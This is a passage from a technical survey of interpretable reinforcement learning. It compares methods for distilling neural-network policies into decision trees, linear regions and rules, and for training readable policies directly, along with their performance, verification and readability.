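1. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Record each state visited, with the action the network would take there, and add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, picking each pair with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses, at each node, the feature and threshold that best separate the actions.

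At the end, the developer keeps the best of the $N$ trees. When a network outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability, so the weight depends on how low the probability of the least likely action is.

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for a version of this method with a convex loss. The bound has the form of DAgger's without the factor $u$, and the loss $\epsilon_N$ now weights mistakes by how much harm they do. The copy therefore does well if it is accurate where mistakes are harmful, even if it often disagrees with the network elsewhere. VIPER itself trains trees, so it is a heuristic without this guarantee.

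### A copy that agrees more and earns less

Bastani and colleagues' Theorem 2.3 shows how poorly a policy's agreement with the expert can predict its return. Their example is a corridor, here with squares numbered from −10 to 10. The agent starts at 0 and can move left, right or down. An exit below square −9 is worth 33 points. Square 10, at the right-hand end, is worth 32.5, and square −10 is a dead end worth nothing. Episodes last up to 33 steps, long enough to reach the exit from any square between the two ends, so the expert always heads for it. From the start, it walks nine squares left, steps down and collects 33.

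Suppose the copy can follow only one of two rules, always left or always right.

| Policy | Agrees with the expert on its own path | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 of 11 squares | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 11 squares | 32.5 |

The copy that goes left makes one mistake, walking past the exit and ending up in the dead end. The copy that goes right disagrees with the expert on every square until the last, and loses half a point. Measuring agreement on the expert's path instead doesn't help, because the left copy scores nine out of ten there and the right copy scores zero. In a longer corridor, the left copy's fidelity gets closer to 100%, but it still earns nothing.

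The return lost per step ranks the copies correctly, at 1 for the left copy and about 0.015 for the right. But it is measured for the action the copy takes, whereas VIPER's weight uses the worst possible action. In the theorem's example, trying to step down where there is no exit ends the episode with no reward. The worst action therefore loses 33 in return on every square except the two ends, so all the weights along the expert's path are equal and VIPER would choose the left copy, which is worse. If the formula ignored that impossible move, only the square above the exit would have a large weight. HIGHLIGHTS has the same weakness because it also uses the worst possible action.

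Similar reversals occur with trained agents. Qian and colleagues copied a deep Q-network that plays LunarLander into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features and picks the highest. The tree matched 78.0% of the network's actions but earned only 45.6% of its return. The logistic regression matched 73.0% and earned 198.4%. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports a copy with 82.9% fidelity that played Ms Pac-Man poorly, and one with 54.7% that beat its original at RoadRunner. A fidelity score doesn't show which actions a copy gets wrong or how much return those errors lose, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting how well the copy will perform.

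### What a tree makes it possible to prove

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree divides the possible states into regions with straight edges and assigns one action to each, which makes it much easier to analyse mathematically than a network.

They first copied a deep Q-network that plays Atari Pong. The network reads the screen, while the tree reads numbers such as the position and velocity of the ball and paddle. A perfect score is 21, and a score of 0 means a draw with the built-in opponent. This is how many nodes a tree needed to reach each score:

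| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Weighting the states reduced the perfect tree to about a tenth of the size. Even with VIPER, gaining the last point required six times as many nodes. A person could follow one decision through the 769-node tree in about nine tests if its branches were balanced, but would struggle to understand all 385 leaves together.

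The researchers couldn't prove that this tree always wins, because they had no mathematical description of how Atari Pong behaves. They instead checked its robustness, meaning how far the numbers describing a state can shift before the tree might change its action. The check took under three seconds for each of five random states. For a comparable neural network, a tool for checking such networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness at a single state doesn't show that the tree's decision there is good.

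For a stronger proof, the researchers built a toy version of Pong with known physics, in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games of 250 steps. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They showed that it is enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from the new position. The physics and the tree both follow linear rules within each region, so the researchers could write this claim as a logical formula. They gave it to Z3, a program that searches for values that would make such a formula false.

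Z3 found a fault that the 50 perfect games had not revealed. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers found two repairs, a slightly longer paddle and an extra node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that situation. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, provided that the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum.

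The cart-pole proof covers less. The tree has three nodes (one decision and two leaves), and it kept the pole up in every test while moving the cart to the right. Z3 proved that the pole stays close enough to upright for the first ten steps, assuming a linear approximation of the physics and starting positions close to balanced.

The researchers also wanted to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole settle at their target position. Neither the tree nor the network in this version of the task was stable, because the reward was only for keeping the pole from falling. They had to replace the teacher with a controller from classical control theory. The tree trained to copy this controller was provably stable near the target, again under an approximation of the physics. A tree can therefore inherit its teacher's faults, and checking the tree can show that the reward left out a requirement.

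On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 4,014 points and the network earned 4,189, a loss of only about 4%. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, so a person could hardly read it. This result is therefore stronger evidence that trees can perform as well as networks than that readable trees can. Kohler and colleagues' comparison of distilled policies covers many more tasks.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

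If the network still chooses the actions, the tree doesn't explain those on which the two disagree. For the LunarLander tree, that is 22% of the network's choices. A user who runs both can see when they differ, but the tree then explains an action the network didn't take.

If the developer deploys the tree in place of the network, only the tree's performance matters. The logistic regression that earned nearly twice the network's return in LunarLander would be a good replacement, but it would explain the network poorly because it must act differently to earn so much more.

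Developers should also choose the training method according to whether the tree will explain the network or replace it. An explanation needs to be accurate in the states the network visits, and behaviour cloning trains the tree on exactly those states. DAgger and VIPER also train it on states that only the tree reaches, and VIPER gives little weight to disagreements that barely reduce the return. These features suit a replacement but can make the tree a worse explanation. Qian and colleagues train their trees on the states the network visits, yet use return as their main measure of success.

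Z3 found a position from which the toy Pong tree loses. The network did not lose from that position, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in it. An engineer who treated the tree as an explanation of the network would have blamed the network for a fault that only the tree had. The proof that the repaired tree never loses also does not apply to the network.

A deployed tree may still need part of the neural network. Qian and colleagues' Atari trees, for example, rely on it to turn the screen into numbers.

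### Several agents at once

Replacing one agent's policy in a team changes the states its teammates encounter. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts VIPER to teams of agents, with the stated aim of deploying the trees rather than explaining the networks. Its simpler method, IVIPER, trains a tree for each agent while all the others keep their networks. Each tree therefore learns to work with expert teammates and may do badly once those teammates are trees too.

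MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a level to one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in each training example. It drops examples in which too few of the agents would act correctly, since one agent's good move may be worth little if its partners fail. It also changes VIPER's weight by averaging the loss from an agent's worst action over the actions other agents might take.

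The researchers tested trees up to six levels deep, with at most 64 leaves, in three simple simulated worlds. When one agent used a MAVIPER tree of that depth and the rest kept their networks, its team achieved at least 75% of the experts' performance in every world. The methods differed more in coordination. In one world, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which one is real. With trees four levels deep, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded about 77% of the time against a range of opponents, compared with 33% for IVIPER's. Each MAVIPER defender relied mostly on the position of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders focused on the real one, which left the other uncovered and could show the adversary which was real.

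These episodes lasted only 25 steps, so errors had little time to build up. The researchers suspect that the task in another environment, where slow predators chase faster prey, is too complex for a tree to easily replace even one prey's network.

### Copies built from Shapley values

Some researchers have tried to build the copy from feature attributions. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, calculates the Shapley values of each state's features and sorts the states into two clusters, one per action. It then finds states about equally far from both cluster centres, on the assumption that the agent is close to switching actions there, and fits a linear boundary through them. Qian and Zhao explain that the method was restricted to tasks with two actions and a few well-defined features, such as cart-pole.

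Qian and Zhao extend it to Atari games by making one cluster per action and finding a boundary state for every pair of clusters. They run the network on each boundary state to get its action, because with many actions, distance alone no longer determines which one to assign. Ms Pac-Man has nine actions and so 36 pairs, which means the copy learns from only 36 states. It may therefore have little information about the ordinary states in which the agent spends most of its time.

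ReShap, the later method from Qian and colleagues, drops this selection and makes its copies by ordinary behaviour cloning on all the states from 1,000 recorded episodes. It still calculates Shapley values, but only to describe which features the network uses. Its trees kept almost all of the return of two networks in Ms Pac-Man, and 98.9% and 102.7% in RoadRunner. In LunarLander they kept between 45.6% and 81.8%, depending on the network. LunarLander, where the trees did worst, is the only one of the three games whose features have names a person can read.

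A third network in each Atari game took the same action in every recorded state. A tree with one leaf copies such a network perfectly, so its 100% fidelity is uninformative. Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out a Ms Pac-Man tree's action in given states. This tested only whether people could follow the tree's branches, not whether they understood the network it copied.

### Linear regions and logic rules

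Trees suit agents that pick from a short list of actions, but many robots choose a continuous quantity, such as how hard to push. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a linear function in each. Every region has a centre point, and a state belongs to the region with the nearest centre. The method starts with one region. It then finds states that are far from the centre and in which the original agent's value network gives the copy's action a low Q-value, adds new centres among them, and refits the functions.

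In a version of MountainCar with continuous force, three regions were enough in one run. Near the valley floor, the force is $-1.846p + 39.945v - 1.567$, where $p$ is position and $v$ is velocity. At $p = -0.573$, the force is −0.51 (leftward) on a car at rest and +0.29 (rightward) on a car rolling right at 0.02. High on the right-hand slope, the force is always 1, a full push to the right.

Harder tasks needed many more regions.

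| Task | Network's return | Copy's return | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 |

The figures are averages over 20 runs. BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, has 24 inputs and four motors, so the copy's 117 linear functions contain 11,700 numbers, yet it still loses over a quarter of the return. Choosing centres at random did slightly better in LunarLander but needed 152 regions, so using Q-values mainly reduced the number of regions. A low Q-value may also mean that the situation is hopeless rather than that the copy chose badly. VIPER's weight avoids this problem because it compares actions within the same state. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

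In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use a program to search for the shortest set of rules that accounts for an agent's recorded choices. A person first supplies the vocabulary for the rules, such as whether a warehouse robot is carrying a shelf and how far away the nearest shelf is. Under one of the resulting rules, the robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf that needs delivering is at most one square to the north.

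The researchers measured how often the rules recommend the action that the agent took. In the warehouse, this share rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the rules fail to account for most of what the robots do. Loading a shelf was the easiest action to capture, probably because a robot loads only in specific circumstances but might turn left for many reasons. The share for loading also stayed fairly steady in larger warehouses, while the share for other actions fell.

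Even 30% may be an overestimate, because several rules can apply at once and the measure gives full credit if any of them recommends the right action. A set of rules that recommended every action in every state would score 100% without explaining any of the policy's choices.

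## Training readable policies directly, and how well they perform

A developer can also train a readable policy directly on reward instead of copying a network. People then read the same policy that learned the task, so there are no copying errors. Most developers still start with a network because decision trees are much harder to train.

### Why trees are hard to train

Deep reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps. The algorithm computes the gradient, which is how a slight change to each weight would affect the expected return, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This doesn't work for a decision tree. Suppose a LunarLander tree fires the main engine when the vertical velocity is −0.05 or less. Moving the threshold to −0.051 changes the action only if the craft's velocity lies between those two numbers, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Small steps also can't turn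 a test on velocity into a test on height.

CART doesn't need gradients, but it is greedy. It picks the best test at each node in turn and never revisits that choice. This fails when tests are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent should push left when exactly one of two readings is high, and right otherwise. Testing either reading alone leaves both actions equally common on each side, so no first test looks better than another. Yet a tree can solve the problem with three tests, one on the first reading and then one on the second reading in each branch. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, built a task of this kind with 200 states. A VIPER tree with three levels of tests scored 0.34, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible policy. The best tree of that size scored 1.

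Trees also make it harder to handle the way data shifts during reinforcement learning. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, point out that changing a test near the top of a tree can send many states down different branches. The agent then behaves differently and reaches different states, so the experience used to learn the lower tests may no longer apply.

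### Soft trees and hard trees

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, made trees trainable by softening their tests. For a state with features $x$, each node calculates

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \phi)}}$$

where $\beta$ holds one weight per feature, $\phi$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the test is. The node gives a share $\mu$ of the decision to its "true" branch and the rest to its "false" branch, and the tree's output is the weighted average of all its leaves. Every number in the tree now has a useful gradient.

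The researchers also asked which learning algorithm suits such a tree. They analysed a row of four states in which the agent should move right from the first two and left from the others, so the best threshold is 2.5. Q-learning could stall at five thresholds, only one of which was the best. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, had a single stopping point at about 2.47. The researchers therefore used a policy gradient method in their experiments.

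A soft tree is hard to read because each node mixes several features and every leaf contributes to every decision. After training, Silva and colleagues therefore keep only the feature with the largest weight at each node and the most probable action at each leaf. Suppose a node has weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.5 on height, a threshold of 0.3 and $\alpha = 10$. When both features equal 0.4, the node gives about 80% of the decision to its "true" branch. The simplified node drops height and tests whether speed exceeds 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Speed is 0.4, so the whole decision goes to the "false" branch.

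Simplifying the tree lowered its score by different amounts in different tasks. In cart-pole the score barely moved, from 500 to 499.5. In LunarLander it fell from 97.9 to −88. The soft tree had beaten the network's 87.7 there, but both were far below the 200 points that count as solving the task. In a simulation where drones track wildfires, the simplified tree scored −36.4 and the network −86.7. The tree shows that the drones never fly south or east. This works because the simulated fires always spread to the northwest, but a firefighter reading the tree could see that the drones would fail if a fire spread the other way.

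Later researchers had less success with these trees. Vos and Verwer excluded them from their comparison because the trees did no better than random policies, and in Marton and colleagues' tests the simplified trees scored only 128 in cart-pole.

Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, uses a hard tree throughout training and softens it only to calculate the gradient. Suppose a node tests whether speed exceeds 0.5, and the speed is 0.4. The method applies the sigmoid function to the difference of −0.1, gets 0.475, and rounds this to 0, so the state takes the "false" branch. When it calculates the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the sigmoid, about 0.25, which is known as a straight-through operator. If the other branch would have led to more reward, training can then lower the threshold, even when a small change wouldn't alter the decision. To keep the tree stable,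 SYMPOL gradually increases the amount of experience it collects between updates to 128 times the initial amount. A neural network estimates values during training, but the finished tree doesn't need it.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Tree copied from the network | Soft tree made hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | −205 |
| MountainCar (continuous force) | 95 | 94 | 96 | −10 |
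| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,343 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −221 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, and the copied trees about 290. SYMPOL's trees matched or nearly matched the network in the first three tasks. In LunarLander, SYMPOL did better than the other tree methods but much worse than the network.

Trees did better in grid worlds, where a test such as "is there lava in the next square?" has a yes-or-no answer. In one grid with a gap in a lava wall, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which also presents these results, says trees are best suited to such categorical environments. Physical control often depends on combinations of quantities, such as position and velocity, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a sloping boundary with steps.

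Marton and colleagues also read a tree policy and found that the agent had learned a shortcut. In one grid world, the goal and the lava were always in the same places, and the tree reached the goal consistently. But it only followed the wall and avoided stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but finding this out required the right test. The researchers then trained a new tree on random layouts, and it learned to recognise the goal. They knew what to look for because the grid world's designers had built it to expose such failures.

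### Solving for the best small tree

When a policy scores badly, gradient training can't show whether the tree was too small or the training failed. Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT, can sometimes settle this by finding the best tree of a given size and proving that no better one exists. It builds on a standard way to solve a Markov decision process as an optimisation problem. Let $x_{s,a}$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The problem is

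$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a}$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The constraint keeps the visits consistent: the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere.

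OMDT adds constraints that force the policy to be a tree. Each node must test one feature against one threshold, each leaf must have one action, and $x_{s,a}$ must be zero unless the leaf that $s$ reaches chooses $a$. Because the visits are part of the problem, the solver evaluates each tree on the states it would reach. The solver also maintains an upper bound on the score of any tree. When the best tree found so far reaches that bound, the tree is proved optimal.

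The researchers limited trees to three levels, with at most seven tests and eight leaves, and gave the solver two hours for each of 13 tasks. The trees came close to the best possible policy in eight tasks, and the solver proved them optimal for their size in seven.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 (proved optimal) |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 (proved optimal) |
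| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In frozen lake, an agent tries to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The proof for the 4 × 4 version shows that no eight-leaf tree on these features can score more than 0.96, so limiting the tree to eight leaves lowers the score by 0.04. In inventory management, a company chooses among 100 order sizes. An eight-leaf tree can use at most eight of them, but this doesn't lower its score.

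The larger frozen lake shows how imitation can waste leaves in a small tree. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side of the map, so VIPER used some of its leaves to copy the policy's actions there. But VIPER's tree was too simple to reach that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used all its leaves on states that its own tree would reach.

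The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into rounds instead. In each round, the method holds the current value estimates fixed, searches for the tree whose actions look best one step ahead, and then recalculates the values under that tree. The researchers tested SPOT on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, allowing an hour per task. In a model of a communication protocol with 4,093 states, OMDT scored 0.05. SPOT scored 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, but slightly below zero without that start. The paper reports the improvement as 1,202%, a figure that is so large mostly because OMDT's score was close to zero. Another reported gain of 506% is an increase from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

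SPOT is guaranteed to find the best policy only if some tree of the allowed size is as good as any possible policy. The developer usually doesn't know whether such a tree exists and wants to find out.

Both methods also need every transition probability in advance. The diabetes study by Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues had only 306 states, which both methods could easily handle. But someone would have to estimate the transition probabilities from 87 patients' records, and the proof would apply to the estimated model, not the patients.

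### Searching over programs

A program can express some policies more briefly than a tree can. A rule such as "give insulin in proportion to how far glucose has risen in the past hour" takes one line of code, while a tree would need a separate leaf for each step in the dose. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and colleagues (2018) define a small programming language for policies and search for a good program in it. According to Xiong and colleagues, the method first trains a neural network and then looks for a program that mimics the network's decisions. The network guides the search because there are far too many possible programs to try them all.

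Rudin and colleagues cited this method for its slight loss of performance, and they add that its programs carried over to new environments. The method produces only deterministic policies and needs inputs that already have a meaning, so it can't work from raw images unless another system extracts the relevant facts. Because the search aims to imitate a network, it may also have the problem VIPER had on the frozen lake, since the best short program may follow a strategy quite unlike the network's.

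### The argument that a simple policy should exist

Rudin and colleagues have a general argument for expecting simple models to do well, which they take from *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). It begins with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For a family of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a best model $f^*$, the set contains every model that is almost as good:

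$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{Loss}(f) \le \text{Loss}(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that falls in this set, and it depends on how researchers count models. In one of Rudin and colleagues' illustrations, each model predicts "yes" below some threshold between 0 and 1. The models with at most two mistakes take up 40% of the possible thresholds, so the ratio is 0.4. If models that make the same predictions on the data count as one, the ratio is 3 in 11.

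The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole ball of complicated models, meaning some model together with every model within a certain distance of it.
2. Suppose also that simple models can approximate complicated ones to within that distance, as decision trees of a certain depth can approximate polynomials.
3. Some simple model then lies close enough to the centre of the ball to be inside it.
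4. Everything in the ball is almost as good as the best model, so this simple model is too.

A larger ball allows a cruder approximation, and so a simpler model. A developer can know that a simple model exists without finding it, which is helpful because the search can be very slow. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* suggests running several standard algorithms on the data as a quick check. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a simple model may be worthwhile.

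*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why the Rashomon set is often large for data on criminal justice, healthcare and lending. It shows that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios, given how practitioners usually train models. When chance decides many of the outcomes, a complicated model can capture little that a simpler one would miss.

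### When the policy produces its own data

The argument was made for a fixed dataset, where a model close to a good one makes nearly the same predictions on the same examples and so has nearly the same loss. With policies, changing a few actions can lead to entirely different states, so two policies that choose nearly the same actions can have very different returns, as in Bastani and colleagues' corridor.

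The argument can still work, but its first step, that many policies perform almost equally well, is harder to satisfy. Suppose a policy qualifies if its expected cost over a 100-step episode is at most 5 points above the best. By the linear bound, a simple policy that errs at rate $\hat\epsilon$ in the states it visits adds at most $uT\hat\epsilon$ to the cost, where $u$ is the most that one error can cost. If $u$ is 2, the simple policy can err in 2.5% of those states and still qualify. If one error can ruin the whole episode, so that $u$ is 100, the bound guarantees that the policy qualifies only if it errs in at most 0.05% of them. Tasks where each error adds little cost therefore leave room for many near-equal policies, likely including simple ones, while long tasks with irreversible mistakes leave much less room.

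The explanation from noise doesn't fully apply here either. Many simulated robots follow exact physical laws, and a policy can be trained on them for as long as needed, so there may be no noise to obscure a complicated policy's advantage. Medical records are noisy, but the noise can also make policies look equally good when they would treat patients quite differently.

A quick test of whether a readable model can do the task is also less reliable in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. When a standard supervised algorithm does badly, that is evidence that the problem needs a different kind of model. A reinforcement learning algorithm may do badly because it failed to find a good policy of the right kind, as when Bastani and colleagues tried to train a decision tree for the cart-pole task by trial and error.

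*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* avoids most of these difficulties without resolving them. It trains every policy on the same fixed set of optimal actions and keeps only those that behave identically. All the policies are neural networks, so the work doesn't show that any of them is simple.

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that a shallow decision tree can act optimally in one class of tasks. An agent has to reach a goal by the shortest route around $k$ rectangular obstacles. In two dimensions, they divide the maze into rectangles by extending the edges of every obstacle across it and drawing lines through the goal. They prove that some shortest route always passes from corner to corner of these rectangles. A tree can therefore find the agent's rectangle,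 compare the routes through its corners and send the agent towards the best one. Each test can halve the number of possible rectangles, so the depth of the tree grows only with the logarithm of $k$. In $d$ dimensions, the depth is at most of order $\log k + 2^d$.

This shows that an optimal policy can be a shallow tree, but a shallow tree can still be huge. With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction and about 40,000 rectangles. It takes eight tests to find the agent's column and eight more to find its row, so a person could follow one decision in about 20 tests, but nobody could read all of the tree's tens of thousands of leaves. The tests that compare routes also use weighted sums of the coordinates, which are harder to read than single thresholds. Kohler and colleagues object that the paper treats its policy as interpretable because it is a tree, without showing that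 anyone could understand it.

### Linear policies for simulated robots

Simulated robots offer more practical evidence for simple policies. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, researchers train agents to make jointed bodies run, hop or swim. Mania and colleagues (2018) showed that linear policies, which multiply each sensor reading by a fixed weight and add up the results, can solve these tasks. They found the weights by random search, trying small random changes and moving the weights in the directions that earned more reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues (2017) had already reported that linear policies trained by policy gradient could compete with neural networks on such tasks.

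Researchers had been using the same robots to demonstrate deep reinforcement learning. If a linear policy can make these robots run, the task did not need a deep network, and a network's success at that task is weak evidence that complicated policies are necessary.

It is less clear whether people can read such a policy. Half-cheetah, the running robot, has 17 sensor readings and six motors, so a linear policy has 17 × 6 = 102 weights, plus any constants. A person could calculate one action by hand, but each motor's force depends on all 17 readings, and the weights don't show how the six motors together produce a run. MountainCar's linear policy is easier to understand mainly because it has only two inputs.

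### Forty thousand simplified policies

Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks from a public collection into 15 kinds of simple policy and compared them on the same tasks. The policies were of four types: linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests use weighted sums of features) and networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units each. Of the roughly 40,000 copies, about 35,000 were for eight classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for four MuJoCo robots and 400 for four Atari games. The Atari policies received lists of objects and their positions instead of pixels.

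A study with people would have been far too expensive for so many policies, so the researchers used two substitute measures of readability. The time a computer takes to choose an action represents the effort of working through one decision, and the policy's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. Both measures depend on how the code is written, since a fast library can process a large network almost as quickly as a small one. The researchers therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python that does one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of very different sizes got almost the same readability scores.

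Speed and size, used as proxies for readability, rank policies differently. Trees choose actions faster than networks, but a network can take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This matches Lipton's point that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

On classic control, the copies almost always matched the original networks' performance. On the MuJoCo robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method. Small networks got the highest rewards on classic control, and trees got the highest on Atari. A small network best balanced reward and readability in LunarLander, while a tree did so in Pong. In LunarLander, policies could be made more readable up to a point without reducing reward. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity may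 help a policy generalise, much as it prevents overfitting in supervised learning.

Some fairly readable policies solved half-cheetah, which has 17 inputs, and Pong, which has 20, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The researchers also trained a model to predict the readability of the best policies from each task's properties. The number of inputs mattered most, accounting for 81% of the model's reliance on task properties in predicting decision time and 36% in predicting size. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 16 tasks.

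The evidence on robots also depends on what counts as solved. Kohler and colleagues lowered some thresholds they considered too strict, and set half-cheetah's at 3,000 points. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) used a network that earned 8,898 on the same robot, so a policy could count as solving the task with about a third of that network's reward.

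Their method is also limited because it compares only policies that copy a network. If a copy scores poorly, a different policy of the same kind could still do well. For example, a linear policy fitted to a network's actions may fail on a robot that another linear policy, found by random search, could control.

Finally, the researchers tested how long it takes to verify policies. A typical question is whether a LunarLander policy would ever push the craft downwards when it is close to the ground. They generated 500 random questions per task and timed those for which the answer was no. Verification became exponentially faster as networks became more readable by either measure. They timed only networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. The result therefore supports choosing a smaller network over a larger one, but it doesn't show whether a tree is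 easier to verify than a network.

### Pruning a large tree

Ringer and Tokic copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, then pruned the trees. They first ran each tree and counted how often the agent reached each node. Their main method removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the policy again. If the reward stays above a set minimum, the nodes stay out. If not, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half, until it finds the nodes the policy needs. The reward check is necessary because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. But if that emergency doesn't occur in the test episodes, removing the node won't lower the reward, and the method could still cut it.

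In cart-pole, the tree shrank to six leaves without losing performance. In a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, the results were less regular:

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |

The tree with 32 leaves earned 78% of the original network's reward and passed the threshold of 200. Its improvement over the 116-leaf tree may be partly chance, since rewards varied so much between episodes, and choosing the best of many pruned trees makes the result look better than it is. Still, the result suggests that a fairly small tree can land the craft, which SYMPOL's score of −57 gave little reason to expect. The two results aren't directly comparable, because SYMPOL's task allowed only a few fixed thrusts.

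Pruning can't produce a good policy from a tree that performs poorly at full size. With up to 1,024 leaves, the half-cheetah tree earned 5,023 points, 56% of the network's reward. The tree for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, earned 1,815, or 46%. For these two robots, single-feature trees performed far worse than the networks, even at sizes much too large to read.

### When a tree stops being readable

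No experiment has established how large a tree people can understand, so researchers set their own limits. Vos and Verwer consider seven tests readable and 68 very complex for humans. On a task where a robot moves through a 5 × 5 × 5 grid, the 68-test tree copied an optimal policy exactly, and their seven-test tree performed equally well. Marton and colleagues describe their trees of about 50 nodes (about 25 tests) as small and interpretable, and regard trees of about 1,000 nodes as suitable for computer verification rather than reading. Judging by these examples, trees stop being readable somewhere between 25 and 68 tests, or roughly 50 to 140 nodes.

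Trees within that limit matched networks or optimal policies in cart-pole, MountainCar, blackjack and several grid worlds, but not in half-cheetah or Walker2d. In LunarLander, the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the tree.

The number of nodes in a tree is only a rough guide to how readable it is. Xiong and colleagues describe a tree with eight leaves that covers all 625 states they count in a game where a tiger chases an antelope on a 5 × 5 grid. In open areas, the tiger moves up if it is in the lower part of the grid and down otherwise. When the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is far to the right, the tiger closes the horizontal gap. People can understand these rules because the features are positions on a board. Ringer and Tokic note that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

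Silva and colleagues tested readability with only 15 people. Participants worked out what a cart-pole policy would do in five situations, using a tree, a list of rules and a network whose weights had been simplified to make the arithmetic easier. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable. After seeing the full network, without the simplified weights, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The study compared types of policy on one easy task, so it doesn't show how quickly understanding declines as a tree grows.

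A reader can follow one decision of a balanced tree with 25 tests by checking about five of them, but following a 500-step cart-pole episode would take about 2,500 checks. Kohler and colleagues suggest that measures of readability may have to count this repeated work, because someone overseeing an agent may need to keep consulting its policy until the task is finished.

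## Deciding from named objects and concepts

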